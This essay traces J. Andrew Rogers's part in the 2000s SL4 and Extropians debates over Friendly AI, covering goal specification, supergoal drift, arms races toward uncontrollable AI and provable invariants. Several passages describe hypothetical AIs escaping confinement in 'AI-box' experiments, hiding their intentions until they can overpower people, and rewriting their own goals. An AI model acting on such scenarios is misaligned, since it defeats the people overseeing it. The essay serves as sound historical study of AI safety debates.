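# J. Andrew Rogers on whether Friendly AI is feasible: the SL4 mailing list debates of the 2000s

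## Rogers, the SL4 list and the Friendly AI proposal

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an artificial intelligence that is designed to benefit people and continues to do so as it makes itself more intelligent. In the early 2000s, members of a few mailing lists for transhumanists, who want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits, argued about whether anyone could build one. J. Andrew Rogers, a programmer, was one of the doubters. The dispute was about whether anyone can specify a goal that is safe to give to a machine far more capable than its makers, whether the machine will still have that goal after rewriting itself many times, and whether anyone can prove beforehand that it will.

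In *Re: AI timeframes*, Rogers (2004) called the case that a sufficiently intelligent AI is uncontrollable "a pretty strong argument from theory". But he closed the message by saying that he generally believed AI to be "theoretically more controllable" than some others on the list did, "if only by matters of degree". He also warned that he was not making a technical case there, so the message is much better evidence of what he believed than of why he believed it.

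### The list

The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first SL4 email to 6 February 2000, five months before the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute, a non-profit, published Yudkowsky's work and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four". A participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky thought most people couldn't reason coherently about technology too many "shock levels" above what they already knew, and that he started the list for people who wanted to discuss the most shocking level. They discussed many wild ideas, but the main one was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the whole range of things a human mind can do.

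According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the new list split off from an older one run by the Extropy Institute, whose members at various times included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Rogers wrote on both lists, and SL4 was the stricter of the two. When Yudkowsky (2002) announced the list's first live chat in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, he described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced topics over the basics. This policy makes the discussions harder for later readers to follow, because people who have agreed not to repeat the basics refer to arguments without stating them. Rogers did so at the point where his reasons would be most useful.

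SL4 had other sceptics besides Rogers. In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, who had written a book with his own analysis of how to make AI safe, posted his *SIAI critique* to SL4 and another AI list. The critique attacked the Singularity Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI. When a defender answered that the guidelines were about minds that derive their own values, Hibbard replied that values can only come from other values. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised Yudkowsky's proposal in print, joined the discussion. Other regulars included Wei Dai, who had several long exchanges with Yudkowsky, and Justin Corwin, who reported on his "AI-box" experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out.

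### Who Rogers was

The messages are signed with two names. A "James Rogers" wrote to the Extropians list from jamesr@best.com in 2000 and 2001, and a "J. Andrew Rogers" wrote to SL4 from andrew@ceruleansystems.com in 2004. The best evidence that they are the same man is the April 2004 message, which shows that people on SL4 knew J. Andrew Rogers as James. An SL4 member named Elias Sinderson had asked "James" to expand on an assertion that nobody could control the results of a successful AI project, and J. Andrew Rogers replied, calling the assertion "my comment".

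A shared theme also supports the identification, though less firmly. In *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, which he signed as James, Rogers (2000) thought an AI arms race plausible, with each government expanding its AI as voraciously as it could while still in theory controlling it. The 2004 message also describes an arms race. But many people on these lists worried about arms races, and the two versions differ. In 2000 he expected AI to improve rather slowly and saw no reason why a superintelligence should appear overnight, whereas in 2004 the competitors are rushing towards a point at which their machines become too strong to control. Rogers could have changed his mind in those four years. The identification rests mainly on the forename, and with that evidence it is very probable.

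A third case is less certain. Metaqualia (2004), in *Re: A conversation on Friendliness*, quotes an online conversation from May of that year between Yudkowsky and someone identified only as "James". The list is the same, and the date is less than seven weeks after Rogers answered to that name. James's subject, whether anyone can show an AI to be safe, is also close to the one Sinderson had raised. But James is a common name and Metaqualia gives no surname, so identifying him as Rogers is only a reasonable inference.

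In his early posts, Rogers did not expect goodwill to come with intelligence. On the Extropians list, Brent Allsop had suggested that beings clever enough to progress deliberately would stop competing and start sharing. Rogers (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, replied that the rules would not change at all and that competition would mostly move out of the physical domain. He argued on economic grounds that an entity that can forecast the costs and benefits of many possible actions will prefer subtle manipulation to brute force, because manipulation gets the same result with fewer resources. Such an entity will also recognize a losing position early and give it up before losing much. On this account, greater intelligence makes conflict less destructive without making anyone kinder, so somebody would have to build friendliness into an AI.

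In October 2000 Rogers wrote that it would be far easier to make a mess by accident with AI than with many other technologies, and that scientists had a very poor record of seeing their inventions used as they, rather than governments and rich backers, intended. He still rejected regulation, both as futile and on principle. When Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute protested that the institute did not plan to deploy AI carelessly, Rogers replied "Good for you" and added that a deployment strategy and a contingency plan, made well ahead of time, go a long way.

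Rogers's posts suggest that he worked on computer systems. In *Re: Hawking on AI dominance*, Rogers (2001) wrote that he knew of no operating system with built-in support for massive parallelism (very many processors working at once). He explained that such a system would run badly on a single processor, and that manufacturers found it cheaper to connect copies of existing machines. He did not think this affected whether AI was possible. In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Rogers (2001) held that one could do AI on almost any reasonable piece of silicon, and that "AI is AI is AI" even where the hardware is too slow to make it useful. He regarded intelligence as abstract computation, with hardware affecting only its speed.

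Eight years later, a post under the fuller name shows the same taste for theory, this time on a peer-to-peer research list and from a third email address. Rogers (2009), in *is the mind a computer*, complained that nearly all mainstream AI lacked any strong theoretical reason why it should work. He preferred the approach of Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who started from algorithmic information theory, which studies the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Hutter's model, AIXI, is an idealised agent that considers every program that could have generated its observations so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Rogers compared it to the Turing machine and noted that real systems could only approximate it. Someone who thinks about AI this way will naturally ask what can be computed or proved about a friendly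 one.

A man named J. Andrew Rogers later had a public career in databases. GeekWire reported that he founded SpaceCurve, a Seattle company for analysing very large streams of location data, after working as vice president of geospatial systems at Neopolitan and doing research for Google Earth. In Xconomy's *With $10M, SpaceCurve Readies 'Third Generation' Big Data Platform*, the company's chief executive described him as having spent nearly two decades as a consultant and troubleshooter on large database problems, which would cover the SL4 years. Neither article mentions AI risk or mailing lists. An account on the forum LessWrong under the name Andrew Rogers may connect the founder to the SL4 poster. The account's user writes with an insider's confidence about the mathematics behind geospatial systems, says he knows of little-noticed AGI research programmes, and distrusts AI risk models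 because their builders cannot agree on elementary computational assumptions. The founder, the forum user and the SL4 poster are very likely the same person, but no document confirms this.

The messages that bear on his identity and outlook are these, in order of date.

| Date | List | Signed | Subject line | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2000 | Extropians | James Rogers | Why would AI want to be friendly? | Competition among intelligent beings |
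| 2 October 2000 | Extropians | James Rogers | Let's hear Eugene's ideas | Arms races, accidents, regulation |
| 6 May 2001 | Extropians | James Rogers | Keeping AI at bay | Whether AI needs special hardware |
| 6 September 2001 | Extropians | James Rogers | Hawking on AI dominance | Parallel computing |
| 10 April 2004 | SL4 | J. Andrew Rogers | AI timeframes | Whether anyone can control a strong AI |
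| 27 May 2004 | SL4 | "James", quoted by Metaqualia | A conversation on Friendliness | Whether anyone can prove an AI safe |
| 12 November 2009 | p2p-research | J. Andrew Rogers | is the mind a computer | Theoretical foundations of AI |

Rogers certainly wrote more than this. In April 2004 he referred to an earlier comment of his own and to a "more technically rigorous argument" about the limits of control, which he left out because it was dry and had already been discussed at length. The SL4 list had fallen silent by 2011 and survives as a web archive with one message per page. With so few of his messages to go on, not finding his reply on some point is very weak evidence that he had none.

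### The proposal

The Singularity Institute published the first full account of Friendly AI, the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), on 15 June 2001. Yudkowsky defined the subject as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that have advanced far enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The difficulty arises because this definition covers every system past that point, however advanced. Yudkowsky expected such systems to pass the human level and keep improving, perhaps very quickly, because they could add hardware and improve themselves, and because transistors switch much faster than neurons.

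Self-improvement of this kind is *recursive* when each version of the AI is better than the last at making the next. An example is an AI that rewrites its own programming routines, then uses the better routines to rewrite itself again. SL4 members were still asking for a model of this process in 2008. McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes an exchange in which Mark Nuzzolilo assumed that a machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces it) than its own. Peter de Blanc's counterexample was a machine that copies itself but adds one to a model number stored in its memory. It has infinitely many descendants, all different, but only finitely many machines can have a complexity at or below that of the first. Some machine in the series must therefore produce one more complex than itself, so the assumption is false.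 But a higher model number is hardly an improvement, so complexity is a poor measure of self-improvement.

Because an AI might improve rapidly, Yudkowsky concluded that no solution may depend on its being unintelligent or believing something false, since it will outgrow both conditions. He also held that a cautious designer should assume that nobody can constrain it by force. This was already most of what Rogers called the strong argument from theory, and the two men did not disagree about confinement. Yudkowsky proposed making an AI that would not need to be confined because it would want the right things.

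In Yudkowsky's proposal, friendliness was to be the system's *supergoal*, the top goal from which all its other goals take their value. Yudkowsky illustrated how goals depend on facts with a planet where two political parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. A traffic controller whose supergoal is to prevent accidents sends cars to the right if driving on the right is safer, and changes sides if the evidence changes. Driving on the right has value to it only as a way to prevent accidents. This lets the system handle situations its programmers did not foresee, which Yudkowsky considered a requirement of any real Friendly AI.

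The AI was also supposed to protect its own supergoal. Suppose that its supergoal is to help people, and that it can rewrite itself to pursue something else. It evaluates the rewrite, like any other action, by its current goal. Because the rewrite would make it help people less, it leaves the goal alone. This is a good argument, but it covers only changes whose effects the AI predicts correctly. The same reasoning would also protect a wrong goal if the AI had one. Yudkowsky did not rely on this argument alone. The book also has sections on the layered detection of mistakes and on "wireheading", in which a system tampers with its own measure of success.

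Two terms from mathematics and computer science bear on whether anyone could do better than a plausible argument, and both occur in the conversation that Metaqualia quotes. An *invariant* is a property proved to hold before and after every change a system makes to itself. For instance, a program that rewrites its own sorting routine might adopt a new version only with a proof that the sorted list will contain exactly the items of the unsorted one. A question is *decidable* if a single procedure answers it correctly, yes or no, in finite time for every case. Whether a whole number is prime is decidable, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop running. "James" wondered whether the correctness of an AI's starting state was decidable at all. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know what James meant by "correct".

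That reply touches on a difficulty already present in the 2001 book. Yudkowsky there summarised friendliness as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but immediately added that the summary was meant for fellow humans and not for an infant AI. He knew the standard objection, in which an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, turns the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. He answered that the story frightens people only because they can all tell that the behaviour is unfriendly. They have some inner machinery for judging this, he argued, and an AI that fully understood it might not need a compromise definition. Even if so, a machine can understand what people would object to and still have no reason to avoid it, so the understanding has to get into the supergoal somehow.

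A Friendly AI must also remain open to correction. Yudkowsky wanted a "truly perfect" one to do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had got friendliness wrong, and to redesign itself if a later researcher found a better philosophy. He put off the question of whether this openness would make the AI's morality more fragile. But the self-protecting supergoal works by rejecting changes to the goal, and an AI has to accept some changes to correct its makers' mistakes.

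## 2000 to 2002: what a goal is and whether it stays fixed

Whether a machine will keep its supergoal depends partly on what a goal is and where the machine gets it. Rogers wrote about this mostly on the Extropians list, whose membership overlapped with SL4's. Only one of his known posts on the subject from these years, from October 2002, went to SL4. He seldom responded directly to Yudkowsky's proposal, so readers mostly have to infer what his posts mean for Friendly AI.

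### Competition and borrowed goals

The Extropians thread "Why would AI want to be friendly?" began in September 2000 with a member called Zero Powers, who imagined being a superintelligence and resenting lesser minds for their "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky answered that only an evolved creature would feel this way, because natural selection had equipped humans to detect cheats and avoid exploitation. He wrote that if all supergoals are ultimately arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people ask "for lack of anything better to do". Hal Finney, a cryptographer, thought that a system choosing its own goals was close to a contradiction, since choosing requires a ranking, which is already a goal structure. Yudkowsky replied that if so, there was no problem.

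Finney's argument shows that an AI's first goal must come from outside its own choices. It leaves open whether the programmers install the goal they had in mind and whether the AI later revises it. When Zero Powers asked what would happen once the AI began to ask existential questions, Yudkowsky said that it shouldn't drop its initial goals just because it noticed they had no ultimate justification, and that it would first need a better alternative. But he added that if an objective morality exists, the initial goals "will get junked anyway". So even in 2000 he did not promise that the programmers' goal would stay fixed whatever the AI discovered.

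Rogers joined the thread to argue that intelligent beings go on competing by subtler means. Eugene Leitl, another member, objected that physical struggle could return once civilisation had filled the available space, and that planners who act on their forecasts change what they are forecasting. Rogers replied that in warfare, heavy armour compensates for not knowing where the enemy is or what weapons he has, while an army that knows these things gains more from mobility. He argued that a large enough advantage in this kind of knowledge makes differences in weapons largely irrelevant, and gave the Gulf War as an example. He closed by mentioning "the (rather obvious) consequences of unleashing an AI on the world" without saying what they were. Presumably he meant that an AI much better than people at forecasting could defeat them without better weapons.

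In another reply to Leitl, Rogers compared such planning to chess and wrote that the better strategy "depends strictly on my goals". On this view, intelligence finds the strategies, but the agent's goals determine which is best.

Competition could also change which goals are common among AIs, even if each AI keeps its own goal perfectly. Christian Weisgerber argued in the same thread that evolution follows automatically wherever there are replicating agents, mutation and limited resources, and that an AI tinkering with itself has only replaced one kind of mutation with another. If some AIs have goals that lead them to make more copies of themselves, those goals will spread. This can only happen if the AIs' goals differ. If a single AI copied its supergoal without error, selection could not change that goal, however much the AI altered the rest of itself. But AIs from rival makers would have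 different goals from the start, and Rogers expected governments to race each other.

### Goals as sources of bias

In February 2002 Damien Sullivan, who had been reading the theses of Douglas Hofstadter's doctoral students, wrote that he saw nothing in their AI designs that would lead a program to have goals of its own. All the complexity served whatever command the program received at the prompt. Rogers replied with a general explanation. In relation to intelligence in its purest form, he wrote, "goals are essentially external bias sources", which generate gradients for doing work as enthalpy gradients do in physics. Enthalpy is, roughly, the heat content of a system. A steam engine does work because heat flows through it from a hot place to a cold one. If everything is at the same temperature, the engine does no work, however good its design. Rogers thought an AI without a bias would also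 do nothing, except perhaps act as an efficient recording device.

On this account, people have goals because biological brains have several sources of bias built into their hardware, and all human goals are subgoals of these. An AI could get its bias from a command instead. Rogers thought such an AI would be just as intelligent as an equivalent machine with a constant source of bias. He suggested classifying AIs as "externally biased" or "internally biased" according to how the biasing mechanism connects to the rest of the system.

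It follows almost directly that intelligence supplies no particular goal. One could also infer, though Rogers did not, that intelligence does not protect a goal either, because if the engine runs equally well on any gradient, nothing in it favours the present one. But this does not refute Yudkowsky's argument for a self-protecting supergoal, in which the AI's reason to keep the goal comes from the goal itself and not from intelligence alone. The physical analogy has no counterpart to this, because a steam engine has no model of what will happen when its fire goes out.

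The two men therefore agreed on more than their reputations suggest, since neither expected a machine to become kind just by being clever. They disagreed about how hard it would be to devise a permanent bias source that would make it so. Rogers thought that finding one "that actually gives the results the designer intends" was an interesting problem and not a trivial one, and he warned of "Faustian unintended consequences". A Friendly AI needs such a bias, so his doubt in 2002 was about specifying the goal, and it would apply even if the goal never changed.

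He gave less support for a related claim, that there is "a good argument" that a constantly biased AI would do far more interesting things in the long run. Sullivan answered "There is?" and said he suspected that a perfect AI would just sit there. One argument for the claim would be that a machine that waits for commands cannot start on a problem that nobody has noticed, which an AI meant to guard people against unforeseen dangers would need to do.

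Rogers returned to the subject on SL4 in October 2002, when Goertzel passed on a summary of Bill Hibbard's book. Hibbard proposed that human happiness should positively reinforce the behaviour of intelligent machines, and unhappiness negatively. Rogers dismissed several of his other ideas but agreed that copying animal emotions into a machine would be "pretty stupid". He regarded emotions as default goal generators that create and alter goals with little outside input. He thought they evolved to get newborn animals to interact with their surroundings and so begin to learn. It seemed to him much smarter to bias a machine externally, for example with human happiness, if only because the experiments would be less chaotic.

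This would keep the source of the goal outside what the AI rewrites when it modifies itself. But the AI would still need an internal mechanism to detect happiness and turn it into reinforcement, and a self-modifying AI could change that mechanism. It might also produce the signs of happiness in ways nobody would welcome. Hibbard addressed neither point in his reply, which was mainly about learning, the meaning of "emotion" and consciousness. Rogers had suggested that external biasing was easier to experiment with, which is probably true for machines that cannot rewrite themselves.

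### Predicting the next step

If somebody does find the right goal, one way to gain confidence in the machine would be to predict what it will do. Rogers had argued about prediction in December 2000, in an Extropians thread on immortality. John K Clark had written that nobody can predict what a finite state machine will do. Such a machine has a limited number of possible internal states, as every physical computer does. Rogers replied that all finite state machines are predictable, with an error rate that depends on the predictor's memory, and that "sufficient" memory is a minuscule fraction of the memory needed to map every state.

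Clark's counterexample was a machine that checks whether each even number above two is the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one that isn't. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so knowing whether the machine would ever stop requires knowing whether the conjecture is true. Rogers (2000), in *Finite state machinery*, answered that Clark had missed the point. Rogers was claiming only that one can predict the machine's next operation and calculate the error rate of the prediction, which he called "provably possible for any finite state machine". He thought this was good enough for many classes of problem. Clark protested that the predictor would have to do the same work as the machine, and that on similar hardware the machine would already have taken the step.

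Both had a point. A machine with a million bits of memory can be in 2 to the power of 1,000,000 states, but a predictor needs far less memory than that, because it can run a copy of the machine. The copy makes no errors, but as Clark complained, it is no faster than the original. A predictor much smaller than the machine may be faster, but for some machines it will do little better than chance. For example, if the million bits are random and the machine reads them out in a loop, such a predictor can store few of them, so it will get about half of them wrong. This is compatible with Rogers's claim that the error rate can be calculated, but not with his stronger claim that he could always say relatively precisely what a machine would do next, unless the predictor has enough memory to hold a copy of the machine.

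He also extended the argument to people. Steve Nichols held that the mammalian brain has infinitely many states. Rogers answered that programs can predict people's attempts at random sequences much better than chance, which he treated as evidence that the mind is a finite state machine. This evidence is weaker than he supposed, because a process that needs unlimited memory can also be predictable. For example, a machine that counts upwards forever, printing 1 at each perfect square and 0 at every other number, needs unlimited memory, yet guessing 0 every time is nearly always correct.

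The next day, Rogers put a limit on his own claim. A predictor's error rate is never zero, he wrote, and each prediction adds its own probable error to the last, so certainty approaches zero as one looks further ahead. If a predictor is right 99.9 per cent of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 1,000 steps in a row right is about 37 per cent, and its chance of getting 10,000 right is about one in 22,000. These posts don't discuss AI safety, but a Friendly AI has to behave well over a very long series of changes, so confidence about the next change would not be enough.

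### Drift, weather and choice

Ben Goertzel thought errors could accumulate in a similar way inside the AI. In March 2002, at Yudkowsky's request, he posted to SL4 a draft on the goals of Novamente, his AGI design. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002) described a network of nodes and links with a node for maximising friendliness. He could approximate Yudkowsky's hierarchy by constantly feeding activation to this node and encouraging links that made other goals its subgoals. But he doubted that the hierarchy would last. If the AI made a small mistake while modifying itself and became slightly worse at judging what is friendly, it would use that worse judgement to guide the next modification, and so on.

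Goertzel thought it would be very difficult to give the AI a second goal of never letting its concept of friendliness change much, because each concept gets its meaning from its relations to all the others. The friendliness node could look the same after a rewrite but mean something different. His best suggestion was to keep the AI in constant contact with friendly humans, since people who often talk to each other tend to keep the same definitions, but he admitted he couldn't show that this would solve the problem.

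In May the argument resumed under the subject line "supergoal stability", in an exchange between Goertzel and Yudkowsky. No post by Rogers in the thread is known. Goertzel wrote that working out from basic theory whether a complicated system will stay stable is "a very hard problem", and that people's intuitions about it are likely to be wrong. He compared goal systems to the weather, about which heuristic arguments had been popular until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. He suspected that the real study of goal systems would begin only when there were AIs of about chimpanzee intelligence to experiment with.

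Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He replied that a Friendly AI is an intelligent being that makes choices, and that anyone who sees a mind's self-improvement as random drift is overlooking "the forces that make it more than random drift". He said the builders would have failed if an observer looked at the finished system and saw only a complex nonlinear dynamic, instead of a mind that understands philosophy and is trying to improve itself. He warned against all analogies, including the ones he preferred, because they lead people to expect behaviour that the builders would have to build in themselves.

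Goertzel's analogy supports caution, but less than it seems to. Lorenz showed that tiny differences in starting conditions can make the detailed weather unpredictable. Some properties of a chaotic system can still be stable, which is why we can know that July in Paris will be warmer than January without forecasting individual storms. Similarly, a Friendly AI's goal could stay fixed even if its thoughts were as unpredictable as the weather. Goertzel had also called the problem very hard rather than impossible.

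Yudkowsky's reply has a different weakness. A mind that makes choices is still a dynamical system, and its choices can keep it stable by correcting errors only if it has something to correct them against. Suppose that each rewrite moves the AI's notion of friendliness one unit along a line, in a random direction. If nothing pulls it back, after 10,000 rewrites it will typically be about 100 units from where it started, because the typical distance grows as the square root of the number of steps. If each rewrite also removes a tenth of the existing distance from the starting point, the typical distance settles at about 2.3 units. But an AI that compares each new version only with the one before it can't make that correction, because it has no access to the starting point. It can approve every step and still end up far away. Goertzel raised this worry in March, and Yudkowsky's message in May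 did not answer it.

A builder could try to provide the missing reference by preserving the whole original AI and letting it judge each successor. This answers Goertzel's objection about the friendliness node, because the original's concepts keep their relations to one another. But the original may be too limited to understand what a far more capable successor is planning. Under Goertzel's own proposal of constant human company, the humans may be too limited in the same way, and a very capable AI might also change them.

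The exchange assumed that the system has a top-level goal to preserve. In a September 2000 message, quoted in Dan Fabulich's reply, Yudkowsky had noticed that most tasks, such as playing chess, go the same way whether the supergoal is friendliness or hostility. The system would therefore learn a great deal about its subgoals, while the top of the hierarchy remained "crystalline and brittle". Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist, went further in the February 2002 thread. He doubted that the idea of a supergoal was even meaningful for many designs, such as neural networks trained by reinforcement, where goals emerge and compete. The argument that a system will protect its supergoal does not clearly apply to such designs.

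An AI might also choose to change its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI among competitors might want to change its utility function, the measure by which it ranks outcomes, in order to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. The others must be able to observe the function at least partly. Suppose a rival threatens to destroy a city unless an AI that cares about people hands over its computers. If the AI can visibly make itself stop caring about that city, the rival can no longer use the threat to pressure it, so the change may be worth making by the AI's present goal. This change involves neither drift nor error. Yudkowsky's argument that an AI judges each rewrite by its current goal still holds, but here the AI judges that it should change the goal. Rogers, who expected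 competition to continue by subtler means, had described the kind of world in which this could happen, though he did not apply it to an AI's own goals.

Goertzel later studied the problem formally, without waiting for chimpanzee-level AIs. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) treats controlled change as an alternative to a fixed goal, which allows for the corrections that Yudkowsky had wanted a Friendly AI to accept.

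## 2004 and 2005: control, specification and proof

Rogers's fullest known statement about control is his message of 10 April 2004 to Elias Sinderson. He began by writing that the list's discussions had shown only that "control" means different things to different people. He used the word in two senses himself. The owner of an AI can lose control of the technology, when other people get it too, or of the machine, when it grows too strong for anyone to direct.

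### The race

Rogers compared AI to money, which has no value unless somebody uses it. A stronger AI has more uses and is worth more, but the more its owner exploits it, the more likely he is to meet a competitor with his own AI. Rogers expected the technology to be cheap to implement, for something so advanced, and relatively easy to steal. A rival with more resources could build a stronger AI and wipe out the first owner's lead, unless the owner strengthened his own as fast as possible. But doing that leads toward what Rogers called "the cliff of general capability", beyond which nobody can control the AI.

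This leaves the owner with two strategies. If he keeps the AI secret and restrained, more aggressive projects overtake him. If he grows it at full speed, nobody catches him, but he soon reaches the cliff. Rogers concluded that the owner would lose control either way and that the average outcome would be almost the same.

Rogers wrote that an owner who strengthens his AI cautiously while a rival moves faster is "only delaying the inevitable". Suppose the owner doubles his AI's strength every year, and a rival starts two years later from the same point but doubles every six months. The rival catches up after four years. If control fails at 64 times the starting strength, the rival loses control after five years. The first owner would have lost it after three years had he also doubled every six months, so his caution delays the loss by two years. That delay could matter a great deal if somebody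 used it to work out how to make a strong AI safe.

Rogers introduced the race as what remains "even if you exclude" the case of an AI too intelligent to control, but the fast owner's downfall is exactly that case. If his machine could not become too intelligent to control, he would win the race and keep control of it. The race explains why people would hurry towards the point where they lose control, but showing that such a point exists requires a separate argument about machines. That is presumably the technical argument Rogers left out. His posts of 2000 suggest one candidate, that a small predictor cannot follow a large machine for long, but nothing in the message connects the two.

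The Singularity Institute had committed itself to the cautious strategy. Emerson (2004) wrote in its May bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, that its policy was not to start any project with a major potential for existential risk until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. Its development team had two confirmed members, and it was looking for donors to match $10,000 towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. If Rogers was right about the race, a richer and less careful project would win it.

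Yudkowsky (2004) saw the same danger, warning in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written that May, that growing computing power helps people who try designs blindly until something works, but not those trying to make AI friendly. He took this as a reason to hurry with the theory. Bill Hibbard thought instead that safety would have to come through politics, which Rogers had dismissed in 2000 when he called regulation futile. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) argued that the institute's plan amounted to building AI before anyone else, and that it was hard to imagine the institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. Even if it came first, he expected the US government to take over the project, as he said it had done with the work of George Davida, a professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device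 in 1977.

### A chat about proof

In May 2004, Yudkowsky and "James" discussed the subject that Rogers had left out in April. If James was Rogers, their conversation is the nearest thing on record to his technical argument. It is known only from a reply by Metaqualia, who quotes it line by line. The post Metaqualia was answering, which might have given James's surname, is missing from the known record.

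Rogers had signed himself James on SL4 as well as on the Extropians list, which is further evidence that he was the James in the chat. In a March 2001 message to SL4 about military uses of AI, James Rogers predicted that machines would evaluate sensor data and advise soldiers while humans would "still pull the trigger". So SL4 members had known a James Rogers for three years by the time of the chat. But the institute ran a chat room for its volunteers, and if the conversation took place there, James could have been someone who never posted to the list. James was probably Rogers, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that James Rogers and J. Andrew Rogers were the same person.

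James opened by doubting whether a correct initial state was "even generally decidable", and Yudkowsky said that he did not know what James meant by decidability. The word "generally" matters because Turing's result is about a single procedure for every program, whereas the builder of an AI needs a proof about only one program and can choose a design that makes the proof easier.

James then made the more modest point that he had a hard time seeing how anyone could make a "provably safe" implementation. Yudkowsky answered with a plan to start with a well-specified invariant and construct a process that obeys it deductively, not just probably. The invariant would require, among other things, that the AI build only new versions of itself that it can prove will also obey the invariant.

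This is a form of mathematical induction. If the first version satisfies the invariant, it builds a second version only with a proof that the second satisfies it too. The second does the same for the third, and so on without limit, provided that the proofs are sound. Yudkowsky presumably ruled out steps that were only probably safe because small risks accumulate over many rewrites, as errors do in a long chain of predictions. The plan also addresses the kind of drift that Goertzel and Yudkowsky had argued about in May 2002, because every version has to satisfy the original invariant rather than just resemble the previous version.

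James accepted this but asked how one proves that the invariant "constrains expression correctly in all cases". By "expression" he probably meant what the AI actually does. Yudkowsky conceded that the effects of an AI's actions in the outside world are uncertain, so a mathematical proof can only maintain a specification of behaviour in the parts of reality that the AI controls almost perfectly, "such as your own transistors".

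An engineer can prove that a thermostat will switch on the heating whenever its sensor reads below 18 degrees, but not that the room will be warm, because someone may have left a window open. Similarly, a proof could show that an AI will always choose the action it rates highest by a certain standard, without showing that the action will turn out well or that the standard is a good one.

Yudkowsky added that one can extend the method to unreliable parts by using several of them. If each of three circuits fails one time in a thousand, and the machine takes the majority answer, it gets a wrong answer about three times in a million. But this works only if the circuits fail independently. If the designer has specified the wrong behaviour, all three will produce it.

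### The smiley faces

Yudkowsky told James that the tough part of the theory was describing an invariant that, if it held, would mean people recognised the AI as friendly. James answered that this was precisely the problem. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI whose invariant is about producing smiling humans. While the AI is young, it does things that people understand and enjoy. After it has improved itself many times, a tiny picture of a smiling face has the same high value under the same invariant as a smiling person, and the AI "tiles the universe with little smiley faces".

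In this story, the AI's power changes but its goal does not. A proof that the invariant holds would be correct throughout, and tests on the young AI would all go well, because making people happy is the best way for a weak machine to get smiles. Specifying a goal is therefore a separate problem from keeping it fixed, and if the goal is specified wrongly, keeping it fixed makes the mistake permanent.

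Yudkowsky had used an earlier version of this example against Hibbard on SL4 in 2003. Under Hibbard's proposal, experts in human behaviour would train AIs to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected, in a passage that Hibbard quotes, that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a goal. He added that the AI would seem to work as long as it could not replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried. The AI in the 2003 version may therefore be concealing its intentions until it can succeed, which the simpler 2004 version does not require.

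In his 2005 critique, Hibbard objected that the example assumes a superintelligence worse than ordinary humans at telling people from dolls and drawings. He also thought Yudkowsky's essay was inconsistent, because it describes a system that recognises human screams. They were still arguing about the example in June 2006, when Hibbard denied that Yudkowsky had shown a general problem with his method.

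This objection is partly mistaken, because an AI can know that a drawing is not a person and still value it as much, just as people who know that saccharin isn't sugar may still enjoy the taste. But Hibbard was right that an AI's ability to recognise happiness should improve as it becomes more intelligent, and perhaps its goal could refer to the improved concept. If the goal depends on a fixed test that the AI learned early on, tiny faces may pass it. They may fail if the goal changes along with the AI's understanding, but then someone has to show that the goal is changing for the better. Goertzel had raised this difficulty in 2002 about the concept of friendliness.

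### Finding the goal in people

Yudkowsky thought the specification was so hard because humans are not "mathematically well-specified themselves". When they examine themselves, they produce simplifications that don't fit, so they cannot transfer their goals into an AI by writing them down. He told James that he was trying to reduce the problem in two ways.

The first was an invariant that "flows through" people. The programmers would specify how the AI's goal depends physically on what is in human brains, which Yudkowsky treated as black boxes, rather than list human goals themselves. The second was a limit on how far the AI may extrapolate from what is in those brains. It would stop when the extrapolation became too chaotic and wait for people to grow up and decide for themselves.

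*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* develops both ideas. Yudkowsky (2004) announced it in *Update to Friendly AI theory* under its first title, "Collective Volition", and said that it was not technical. In the essay, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky said that Fred's *volition*, roughly what he would want if he knew the facts, was for box B. The AI was to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and to act where those wishes agreed.

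The essay also makes the idea of chaos more precise. *Spread* is unpredictability in what a person would come to want, and *muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one but complain if he didn't. When the two together are too high, a young Friendly AI leaves the question pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way.

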